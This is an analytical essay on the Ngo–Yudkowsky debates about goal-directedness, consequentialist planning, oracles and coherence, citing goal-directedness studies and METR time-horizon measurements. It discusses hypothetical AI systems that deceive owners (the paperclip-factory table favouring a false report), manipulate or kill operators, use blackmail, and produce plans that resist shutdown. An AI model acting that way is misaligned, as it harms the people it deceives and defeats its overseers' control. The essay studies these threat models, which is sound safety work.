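Ngo then asked what makes planning a search. He said that when he writes a poem line by line, he may plan only a few words ahead, yet the whole poem ends up highly optimised. Yudkowsky replied that the strength of a search matters more than its details. Ngo objected that he thought of search as considering many possibilities, and he might have considered only a couple when writing the poem.

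The poem is a hard case because the poet arrives at one poem out of far more than anyone compared. Suppose writing it takes 50 choices, each between two phrases. The poet considers only 100 phrases, but there are 2⁵⁰ possible poems, or about a quadrillion. Choosing phrase by phrase works only if a phrase that sounds right now usually suits the whole poem too. The poet's ear for this comes from years of reading and practice, so much of the poet's success depends on earlier learning, as the cat's does.

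Language models also write a little at a time, but they can look ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which models settled on later words before producing the ones in between.

Ngo linked his doubt to a distinction that Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, had drawn between selection and control. A selection process looks through several options and picks one, as a chess program does with moves. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, steers towards its target from moment to moment and cannot go back and try another option. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky counted control as search, and gave the example of a footballer dribbling a ball down the field. Yudkowsky did not answer directly, but his next example involves no thinking at all, which suggests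 that he did count control as search.

### The outcome pump

The example came from an unpublished story by Yudkowsky about time travel in a universe where history must be consistent. Events must lead the traveller to do exactly what he has already done in the past. The time machine's builders die because they would otherwise have stopped him from going back, and the requirement of consistency is enough to cause their deaths. Yudkowsky said he already knew two examples of strong optimisation, human intelligence and evolution, but needed this third one to see what they had in common.

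Yudkowsky later turned the idea into the paperclip-making time machine. Ngo recognised it as similar to the Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's older writing, an imagined device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Suppose somebody attaches one to a paperclip machine and sets it to accept only days with at least 200 clips. Without the pump, the operators come to work on 999 days in 1,000, and the chance of reaching 200 clips is 1 in 10,000. On the remaining day an accident keeps them away, the machine runs unattended, and the chance is 1 in 2. Accidents therefore occur on 83% of the days that reach 200 clips, so the pump makes a rare accident the likely result, though nothing inside it represents an operator or an accident.

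Yudkowsky used the time machine to show that danger does not require a malicious mind. He also hoped it would stop people from imagining a superintelligence that overlooks strategies they can see themselves. If we can see how a superintelligence could get a certain number of paperclips, he said, we should expect it to get at least that many. He did not claim that a superintelligence could do everything the time machine could, such as the equivalent of buying winning tickets in a truly random lottery. A superintelligence would have to rig the lottery.

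The pump is a good argument that optimisation doesn't need a mind. But it isn't evidence that a trained AI would resemble a pump, because a pump can reach any outcome that physics allows, while a trained system is limited by its abilities. Ngo raised this gap when he asked why gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts a neural network to improve its score, should produce strong general optimisers more often than other systems that score well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard one optimises. The rest of his case for expecting such systems is his argument that general patterns are easier to find than many separate tricks.

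After publication, a LessWrong reader suggested distinguishing outcome pumps, which an observer would judge effective at achieving outcomes, from consequentialists, which have a structure that does its own considering and evaluating. Yudkowsky asked the reader to set the second idea aside at first and to "understand the work before understanding the engines". He allowed that one has to study the engine, such as a human brain, when a person has done difficult work without the dangers Yudkowsky predicts. So he started from the plan sense of "goal" and left the search sense for later, while Ngo had been asking about the engine all along.

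### Different conditions, same outcome

One weakness of the test Yudkowsky gave for people and food is that very simple things pass it. A thermostat passes because it keeps a room at 20°C on both cold and mild days. It passes only weakly, because it handles one kind of change, and only while the heater is strong enough. A cat can catch mice that run left, run right or freeze. How strongly a system passes depends on how many kinds of change it can handle and how unlikely the outcome would have been without it.

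We also have to say which outcome stays the same. In a barn, "catches mice" and "chases small things that move" predict nearly the same behaviour, so watching more hunts there would not show which description is right. But cats also chase the spot of light from a laser pointer, which they can never catch or eat.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the test into a definition of agents as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

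Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. If it switches to the left, it had been choosing right because of the cheese, rather than going right regardless and getting the cheese by luck.

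Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it carries on as before and makes a cold room colder. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the system generally does not once its weights are frozen. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that made them, which is very close to Yudkowsky's account of the cat. By their definition, a cat that learns a new way to hunt when the old way fails is an agent by itself, while an instinct that never adjusts counts as one only together with the evolution that produced it.

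### Degrees of goal-directedness

The definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, while the thermostat and the cat seem to differ by degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their score is the amount by which a supposed goal improves predictions of the system's choices over random guessing. For a single choice among *n* options, one can write it as

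score = max over β of E[ln p_β(choice)] − ln(1/*n*)

Here p_β(choice) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to the choice the system actually made, and E is the average over the system's choices. β sets how reliably the modeled goal-seeker pursues the goal, and the score uses the β that best predicts those choices.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives it an 80% chance of doing so, so the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two options gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, since the cheese's position predicts both equally well.

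MacDermott and colleagues also tried the score in a simulated grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square, but only 18.9 when the target covered four squares. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it, because more policies reach it. When the researchers let their program look for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked like a policy with a narrower goal. The cat's behaviour similarly leaves it unclear whether the cat is after mice or anything that moves.

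They also prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later. For example, if a cat's hunting affects how many kittens it has only through the mice it catches, the cat will look at least as goal-directed towards catching mice as towards having kittens, even though evolution favoured the hunting for its effect on the number of kittens.

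MacDermott and colleagues describe two limits of the score. It applies only to the range of situations in which the system was observed, and a different range can give a different score. It also depends on the outcome chosen, so a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right one. Any system that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it writes.

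### Tests on language models

A system can miss a goal because it is not trying or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses for a goal it has been given. Tom Everitt had worked on both of the earlier papers, and another co-author was Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky's partner in the November debate. Their measure is

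goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task. From its errors, they calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model has then gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random towers, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

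They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness captures something fairly stable about each model. The measure covers only the goal given in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model has aims of its own.

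Arghal and colleagues came closest to running Yudkowsky's test as he described it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through grids with walls, and then reflected the grids, rotated them or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well the model did. In other grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model sometimes still went for the useless key, much as a cat chases a spot of light. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

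They also recovered plans several moves long from the model's internal activity, along with a rough map of the grid showing the approximate positions of the model and the goal. Yudkowsky had warned that one might search a brain neuron by neuron and find nothing. In this simple setting, the researchers looked at patterns across many neurons and found some of what a planner needs.

### A mouse in a jar

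Whether the goal is in part of the cat's brain, the whole cat, or the cat together with its ancestors is mostly a question of words. Ngo and Yudkowsky did not disagree about what the visual cortex does or how a cat learns to hunt. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues can call a thermostat an agent or not, depending on whether they include its designers, without changing any prediction about the room's temperature.

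Ngo and Yudkowsky did disagree about how an AI would handle new situations. Suppose the mouse is in a glass jar with a screw lid. A cat will probably paw at the glass, because neither experience nor evolution has prepared it for lids. A person will unscrew the lid, even if they have never seen a mouse in a jar. Both might catch mice reliably in a barn, so both would pass the test of getting the same outcome in different conditions, as long as those conditions were familiar. Ngo thought an AI might do important research while remaining more like the cat, highly capable at what it had trained on and much less capable elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected that, by default, an AI capable enough for a pivotal act would be more like the person.

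The experiments so far provide little evidence about which of them was right. A rotated grid is no harder than the original, and stacking blocks is a familiar kind of problem. Researchers could base a better test on Kenton and colleagues' definition by changing how a system's actions affect the world, in a way that its training never included, and seeing whether it finds a new route to the same outcome. They would also have to let the system discover the change, since even a very good planner cannot adapt to a change it has no way of detecting.

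## A planner that only answers hypothetical questions

Later on 8 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that training had produced a system that could make much better plans than any person. The system would write its plans down for people to look at, but would not carry them out. Ngo called it an "epistemic subsystem", meaning that it provided knowledge rather than acting, and asked why developers would be likely to get a full agent first.

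Yudkowsky said the name confused him, because a system that searches through plans and outputs the high-scoring ones was exactly what he thought dangerous. He asked where the extra safety came from. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, a laboratory makes the same DNA whether the system sends it the sequence directly or a person reads the sequence on a screen and retypes it in an email.

Ngo went back to the visual cortex. It recognises objects without choosing its outputs for their consequences, so he asked why a planning system could not produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky invited him to guess the answer. Ngo guessed that a planner trained on people's ratings of its plans may learn to write plans that get good ratings, which are not always good plans.

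### Water that is not wet

Yudkowsky said that the planner in Ngo's guess would still be a consequentialist, since it would choose plans for the outcome of people approving them. But his own answer applied even if training gave developers exactly the planner they wanted. That planner would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, because nobody has a use for any other kind. He said that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", and that someone with no preference among outcomes would lie on the ground twitching at random. He thought the consequentialism was in the work rather than in the system doing it, and said that a time machine could do the same work without thinking.

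This is true almost by definition in the plan sense of "goal", since a plan for curing a disease has to favour outcomes in which the disease is gone. But Ngo wanted to know what the planner itself was doing, so he tried again. He imagined giving the planner a goal and a situation that nobody is in. Its plan would achieve the goal if somebody in that situation followed it. He thought this planner was different from an agent that is "directly trying to achieve goals in the situation it's actually in".

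In his written summary of 10 September, Ngo defined consequentialism as "problem-solving skills + using those skills to choose actions which achieve goals". His planner has the skills but does not use them to pursue goals of its own, so he described it as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. It has a goal in the search sense but not in the motive sense.

### An imaginary factory and a real one

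Suppose the planner gets a description of a paperclip factory and has to find the plan that yields the most clips in 30 days. In the description, the factory makes 1,000 clips a day but is losing money. At the end of day 10 the owner will read a report from the manager, and she will close the factory if she learns about the losses. The manager can stop the machines for the first three days to upgrade them, after which they make 1,500 clips a day.

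| Plan | Days of production | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade, honest report | 10 | 10,000 |
| Upgrade, honest report | 7 | 10,500 |
| No upgrade, false report | 30 | 30,000 |
| Upgrade, false report | 27 | 40,500 |

The planner outputs the last plan. If the factory is imaginary, this does no harm, because there is no owner to deceive. Now suppose the manager of a real factory types in a description of it, and every figure matches the imaginary one. The planner does the same calculation and prints the same plan. If the manager follows it, a real owner gets a false report. Nobody has changed the program or made it care about paperclips. Yudkowsky told Ngo to imagine this step, in which somebody feeds the planner "the actual world as its hypothetical". He said the danger was in the structure of planning, though he expected people to look for it in whether the system cared about reality.

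Ngo's distinction still holds in this example. The planner ranks each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out. An agent that wanted real paperclips would also have to consider whether anybody would, since the manager may read the plan and refuse. Suppose a plan openly calls for a false report, and the manager follows it 10% of the time and otherwise reports honestly as before. That plan yields 0.1 × 40,500 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 13,050 clips on average. If the same plan hides the false figures in a spreadsheet and the manager follows it 80% of the time, it yields 0.8 × 40,500 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 34,400.

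In the notation used for the paperclip machine, the planner looks for the plan *a* with the highest S(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the result of carrying out *a*. The agent looks for the message *m* with the highest S(R(*m*)), where R(*m*) is the result of showing *m* to the manager. The agent would choose the disguised version, while the planner scores both versions at 40,500 and so favors neither. Ngo's planner therefore offers some protection, because it doesn't try to hide the lie from the manager. But it doesn't try to point the lie out either, and a long plan may contain steps that no reader understands.

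### What each of them granted

Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo had described a coherent kind of planner and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce one. Developers could reward a system only for plans about imaginary situations and still get one that cares about other things, just as natural selection rewarded only reproduction and produced humans who care about other things. He also worried about the plans themselves, since an output that would kill or corrupt the operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real ones. For example, if somebody asked how the manager of an imaginary factory could persuade its owner to change his mind, a strong enough planner could answer with a letter that persuades almost anyone, including the person who asked.

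Soares said that some readers would still see a difference between a system that describes plans and one that executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version, meaning that a programmer could add a single instruction telling the computer to run whatever the planner wrote.

Ngo hoped to widen the difference through training. He thought of a plan as having a part that is cooperative toward whoever carries it out and a part that is adversarial. Training might keep the adversarial part small, for instance by letting only the broad outlines of a plan through. He granted that the two parts do not differ in kind and that nobody could separate them. The factory example shows why, since predicting how the owner will react to a report helps the manager write a false report as much as a clear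 one. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's idea to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. He said people distinguish sharply between making paperclips and manipulating the staff, but the AI's own model of the world need not include that distinction.

Yudkowsky said he could easily write a very safe program that prints a short plan such as "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that to find a plan that does more than this, and that people have not already thought of, an AI must understand a great deal about the world. Ngo answered that he had no particular world-saving plan in mind and was only trying to get clear about consequentialism.

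Yudkowsky's reply shows that a short plan can still be dangerous, but it leaves open the possibility that some short, useful answers are less dangerous than long ones. For example, the structure of a new drug is hard to find but takes one line to write down, and people can test the drug before they rely on it.

### One per cent of its thoughts

Ngo was thinking of systems only just intelligent enough to plan and do research beyond human ability. He asked whether training could, as he hoped, bias such a system towards spending 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He did not assume the AI would start out distinguishing these two activities. Walking about and thinking are likewise both just things people do, but evolution has separated them sharply.

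Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For the system to be safe, that share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought. Suppose the design takes 10,000 hours and finding a way to kill the operators takes 20. A system that spends 1% of its time on the second problem has 100 hours for it, so it will find a way. At 0.1% it would have only 10 hours, which is too few, but a project ten times as long would give it 100.

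Yudkowsky was therefore right that a percentage is the wrong measure of safety. But he had changed the example from manipulating people to killing them, and he assumed that a system that finds such a plan will use it. A bank's security staff spend many hours working out how somebody could rob the bank without robbing it themselves. Whether a system uses a plan it has found depends on what it selects its actions for, which is Ngo's question about motive. If a planner ranks plans only by their results in an imaginary factory, killing its real operators would not improve a plan's ranking.

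Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as claiming that "no training regime" would produce a split of 99 to 1. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the training methods that people will come up with first, before somebody else destroys the world.

### A plan that is frightening whoever wrote it

In his notes of 12 September, Soares restated Yudkowsky's point so that it did not depend on what had produced the plan. Under the heading "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", he imagined a document that describes how to found and run a start-up and become rich and admired. Most such documents would fail in practice. If this one succeeded almost every time someone followed it, it would have to explain how to recognise competitors and respond to them, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for analysing their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. It would also have to bring its user back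 on course whatever went wrong. Soares said that such a plan is scary regardless of where it came from, and that its power does not determine what it aims at.

Soares admitted that a real AI would probably react to events and replan rather than hand over one finished document. He still counted this as a plan, along with a loop in which people and an AI re-evaluate together, insofar as that loop works. This is a very broad use of the word. Someone following a fixed document may discover too late that they dislike where it is going, but people who reconsider each step can stop. Soares would have to show that a successful plan gets around their objections as it would any other obstacle.

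Shah had trouble with the same point in November. In his draft summary, the misaligned optimisation behind a plan was dangerous "even if there was no 'agent' that specifically wanted the goal". Yudkowsky rejected this, although it looks like a fair paraphrase of Soares's heading. He called it confused, said he would never offer it as a restatement of his own opinions, and added that he would try to talk without the word "agent" if people got stuck on it. Shah probably meant to reassure readers that the argument didn't depend on an inner desire. To Yudkowsky, the phrase still suggested that such a desire is a separate component that can be present or missing, a view he had warned Ngo against in September.

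Yudkowsky also denied that a system that only states plans would be a significant improvement. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because in September he had been talking about plans for imaginary situations, whereas Shah's summary concerned plans that people would carry out to save the real world. Yudkowsky said that if the plans were too weak to do harm, the AI would be about as useful as a rock.

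Shah was more hopeful. He argued that the people carrying out a plan would notice if it led somewhere they did not want to go, unless the plan was complicated. Having people carry out the AI's plans might therefore raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes fatal, perhaps far enough to allow a pivotal act first. Ngo did not rely on human caution in general, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use even a narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

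### A list of every plan that cures cancer

Raemon, a LessWrong writer, published *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* in January 2022, about two months after the first log appeared. The post is a lightly fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in which Raemon tries to work out why thoughtful people kept missing Yudkowsky's point.

Raemon at first supposed that the danger came from agents that form inside a trained system. Wentworth's example has no such agents, only a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nobody has chosen a plan or acted on one yet. Because of instrumental convergence, most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and most of those do so in ways that people would hate. Human values are complicated, so a plan that ranks highly only because it is likely to work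 is unlikely to respect them by chance.

If a researcher builds an honest oracle, an AI that only answers questions, the oracle still has to find a good plan among all these bad ones. The researcher can inspect its suggestions, but this helps only if people can tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read an enormous number before they find a harmless one.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted in the comments that rarity was much of an obstacle. Singling out one plan in 100 takes about 7 bits of information, or 7 yes-or-no answers, and singling out one in 10 billion takes only 33. People could train a model to imitate their judgements and use it to guide the search. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that if one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, people would need about 100,000 years to find the first one they approve. Steinhardt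 answered that people can also say which of two bad plans is better, so training can move towards good plans before it finds any. His answer works if people judge the comparisons correctly, and Raemon's other worry was that they might not.

In the most popular reply, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it plainly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to suppose that it succeeds for taking over the galaxy. Its form therefore can't show whether it succeeds for curing cancer. Ngo said he did not understand the intuitions Yudkowsky used to draw the line between tasks where the argument fails and tasks where it succeeds, and he found it suspicious that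 most people fall short of that line while Einstein does not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a person whose only aim was to be the best at chess would get a strong chess program, or the money to build a stronger one, instead of studying the game. A powerful general AI with that aim might gather resources and kill its opponents. He thought existing chess programs do what we want because they can choose only legal moves. Another reader, Martin Randall, imagined an oracle that tells its user to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

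Ngo agreed with nearly everything Mowshowitz wrote but thought it was very little evidence on his question. He accepted that a highly intelligent agent will do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task will be. He pointed out that humans took over the world without having proved the Riemann hypothesis, because their general intelligence suited them better to building civilisations than to mathematics. AI might have the opposite strengths. This argument is harder to answer than the one about the hypothetical planner, because it does not require anybody to keep a plan separate from its execution. It is a prediction about the order in which abilities arrive, so evidence can settle it.

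### Plans too long to write down

Soares raised another difficulty in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. The world is so large and chaotic that nobody can write a full plan for a hard task in advance. Suppose that a research project consists of ten experiments with ten possible results each, and that the right choice of experiment depends on all the results so far. A plan that covers every case needs one instruction for the first experiment, ten for the second, 100 for the third and so on, or 1,111,111,111 in all. A scientist who thinks about each result as it comes in makes only ten decisions. Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. He concluded that an oracle asked for a world-saving plan has four possible outputs:

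- It finds no plan, which makes it about as useful as a rock.
- It runs out of memory and time, which is no better.
- It gives a plan that involves running some reasoner in real time, and people then have to align that reasoner.
- It asks for observations as they arrive and outputs only the next action, which by default people will not understand. The oracle is then the thing they have to align.

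This argument allows for Ngo's distinction, since a planner may well reason about consequences without acting on them. But for a hard enough task, people will also need something that responds to real events, and calling the planner an oracle does not make that other thing safe. Soares allowed that the argument may not cover everything. He thought a huge amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without a reasoner, though he knew of no pivotal act that easy. Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, suggested that written instructions might be enough to beat one particular chess player once. Soares agreed that this was plausible and that a plan can be compressed to different degrees.

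The reasoner could also be a team of human scientists who start from a short plan and work out the rest. Ngo similarly said in September that people might achieve a lot by filling in the gaps left by less general AI.

### Language models in loops

Developers turned language models that answer questions into agents by writing a loop, often called a scaffold. The model receives a task and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. A basic scaffold is a short program, though longer than the single line Yudkowsky spoke of. It puts the model in the last position on Soares's list, receiving observations and producing the next action. With a scaffold, a model that can explain how to repair a server can also log in and repair it.

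Turning the adviser into an agent was thus as easy as Yudkowsky said. In his thought experiment, however, nobody changes the planner in any other way. In practice, reinforcement learning drove the later gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the success of these agents does not show how well a pure planner would have done in the same loop. It also does not show that the agents have aims of their own, since they normally work on whatever task somebody has typed in.

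### A week of human work

Ngo expected his AI, trained on short experiments, to lose coherence if it ran for a week or a month, as GPT-3 did in long texts. Researchers have since found a way to measure something similar.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. Most of them worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers then fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

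p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR's estimate of *h* for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes, and the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes. These two figures give *b* = 0.53. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model would complete about 22% of those that take a person 160 hours, or roughly a working month. The method assumes, rather than shows, that there is no task length at which the model's success rate suddenly drops.

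Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example and gave the doubling time as about 3.6 months. The report drew on *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). One of those colleagues, Beth Barnes, had commented on Ngo's write-up in 2021.

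METR estimates GPT-3's time horizon at nine seconds, so a 40-hour week is 16,000 times as long. Such ratios are hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

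*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and an AI may finish much sooner. Ngo was talking about how long the AI itself runs, so these measurements do not test his example directly. They do make it less plausible that AI would excel in short bursts but remain useless on long projects. But Ngo expected an AI to lack long-term memory if it trained only where such memory brought no benefit, and developers who want to sell agents for long tasks have a strong reason to train them differently.

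The agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research requires a lot of this kind of judgement, and Ngo wanted an AI with little agency for that research above all. He had hoped that AI would become good at it before becoming agentic. By late 2026, models could work through a week's worth of programming on their own but still could not design an evaluation that METR wanted to use. This is the reverse of the order he hoped for, although a software task set by someone else measures only part of what he meant by agency.

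## An agent that loses by trading apples and oranges

Near the end of the session on 8 September, Ngo asked how much of a consequentialist's power came from explicit reasoning about utility functions and the laws of rationality. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky replied that such reasoning was one possible later stage. Before that, he said, a system under pressure to do difficult things has to get its different thoughts to work well together, which he described as having to "stop stepping on your own feet". When Ngo asked if he meant something like self-control, Yudkowsky said no and described an agent that keeps losing fruit by trading apples and oranges.

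He called the missing property coherence. An agent is coherent if the parts of its behaviour do not work against each other. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that a plan for a very hard task has to be coherent to succeed, and that coherent behaviour looks like pursuing expected utility.

### Expected utility

Expected utility combines how much an agent wants each outcome with how likely the outcome is. For an action *a*, one multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome *o* by the probability that *a* leads to it, and adds the results:

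EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose an agent can have six apples for certain or take a gamble with a 70% chance of ten apples and a 30% chance of none. The agent assigns a utility of 0 to having no apples, 8 to having six and 10 to having ten, because the last few apples matter less to it than the first few. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent takes the six apples, even though the gamble yields seven apples on average. It would gamble if the chance of ten apples were above 80%.

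Yudkowsky applied expected utility more broadly than this sum suggests, to anything that gives weights to paths through time, even if nobody puts numbers on outcomes. Someone who carries an umbrella in April but never prepares for a meteorite is weighing possibilities this way, and the weights determine how much effort each possibility gets.

### Five apples for four

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, the agent trades five apples on Monday for something that it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday. It then trades the two oranges for four apples, leaving it with one apple fewer than it started with. If it starts with 20 apples and keeps accepting these trades, it has four left after 16 rounds, which is too few for another.

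No fixed values for apples and oranges justify both trades. Let an apple be worth *x* to the agent and an orange *y*. The first trade is acceptable only if 2*y* ≥ 5*x*, and the second only if 4*x* ≥ 2*y*. Together these require 4*x* ≥ 5*x*, which is false if apples are worth anything. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

The agent does not have to do this algebra to stop losing apples. Yudkowsky argued that training on results can correct one habit at a time until the habits fit together. He compared this to a long piece of arithmetic, in which a person who follows a local rule at every step reaches a conclusion that is true of all numbers without checking each statement against every number. He also saw coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself. He described habits that fit together as an imperfect shadow of a larger mathematical structure, which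 he called Utility. He said people had looked for alternatives, but he knew of no other structure for problems of this kind.

### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky was relying on a group of mathematical results that people in AI safety call coherence theorems. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about preferences among lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four conditions:

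- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other half of each lottery is the same. This holds for any other probability above zero too.
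- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The fruit trader violates transitivity because it prefers five apples to four apples, four apples to two oranges, and two oranges to five apples.

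The theorem itself is not about trades or losses, so connecting it to them requires a further argument that an agent who breaks a condition can end up worse off by its own standards. The theorem also takes the probabilities and the list of outcomes as given, and the agent can want anything.

Yudkowsky complained that people dismissed such results because it would take infinitely many choices to identify an agent's utility function exactly. That is a poor reason, because anyone can see that the trader is losing apples without knowing how many it would trade for a pear.

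### Plans that lase

Soares made the same argument about whole plans in his notes of 12 September, under the heading "If a plan is good enough to work, it's pretty consequentialist in practice". He imagined forcing a large language model of the time to write a detailed plan for saving the world. The plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and contain steps that undo one another. For example, an expedition might sell its ten tents to buy a boat, and later sell the unused boat to buy eight tents.

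Yudkowsky had compared coherent thoughts to the light in a laser. Unlike a lamp's light waves, a laser's travel in step and in the same direction, so the beam stays narrow over a long distance. Soares said that a plan "lases" when its steps all push towards one outcome, and later used the same image to explain why such a plan would tend to resist shutdown.

Soares also compared planning to forming a mental picture of a maze. Someone who imagines walls at random will get the maze wrong. The picture is accurate only to the extent that the imagined walls depend on evidence about the real ones. In the same way, he wrote, the steps of a plan avoid defeating one another only to the extent that the plan is consequentialist. He expected this to sound almost like a tautology, and added that he was trying to make the argument clear to Ngo rather than to prove it.

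This claim about goals in the plan sense is convincing, but a plan can also fail for other reasons. If the expedition's route depends on a bridge that fell down last winter, the plan may fail even if its steps fit together perfectly. A plan with some waste can still succeed, since eight tents may be enough. So the argument needs an estimate of how much coherence a hard task requires. Soares guessed that Ngo would disagree about that estimate. Ngo might accept that the strongest plans lase and still think people could save the world with plans that don't.

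Ngo's doubts came partly from observing humans, who are the most capable planners we know but whose goals, moral rules, styles of reasoning and willingness to conform vary greatly with the culture they grow up in. He thought that an AI only a little above human level might also differ greatly from the ideal consequentialist, in ways its developers chose. Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things", and that if creatures that worked even worse could build computers, they would be having this conversation instead. He expected such differences from the ideal to shrink as ability rose, and thought this was already visible at Einstein's level. He gave the example of von Neumann, who was brilliant, knew about utility functions and had helped to generalise them. His example is weak evidence, because a person can prove theorems about consistent choice and still choose inconsistently.

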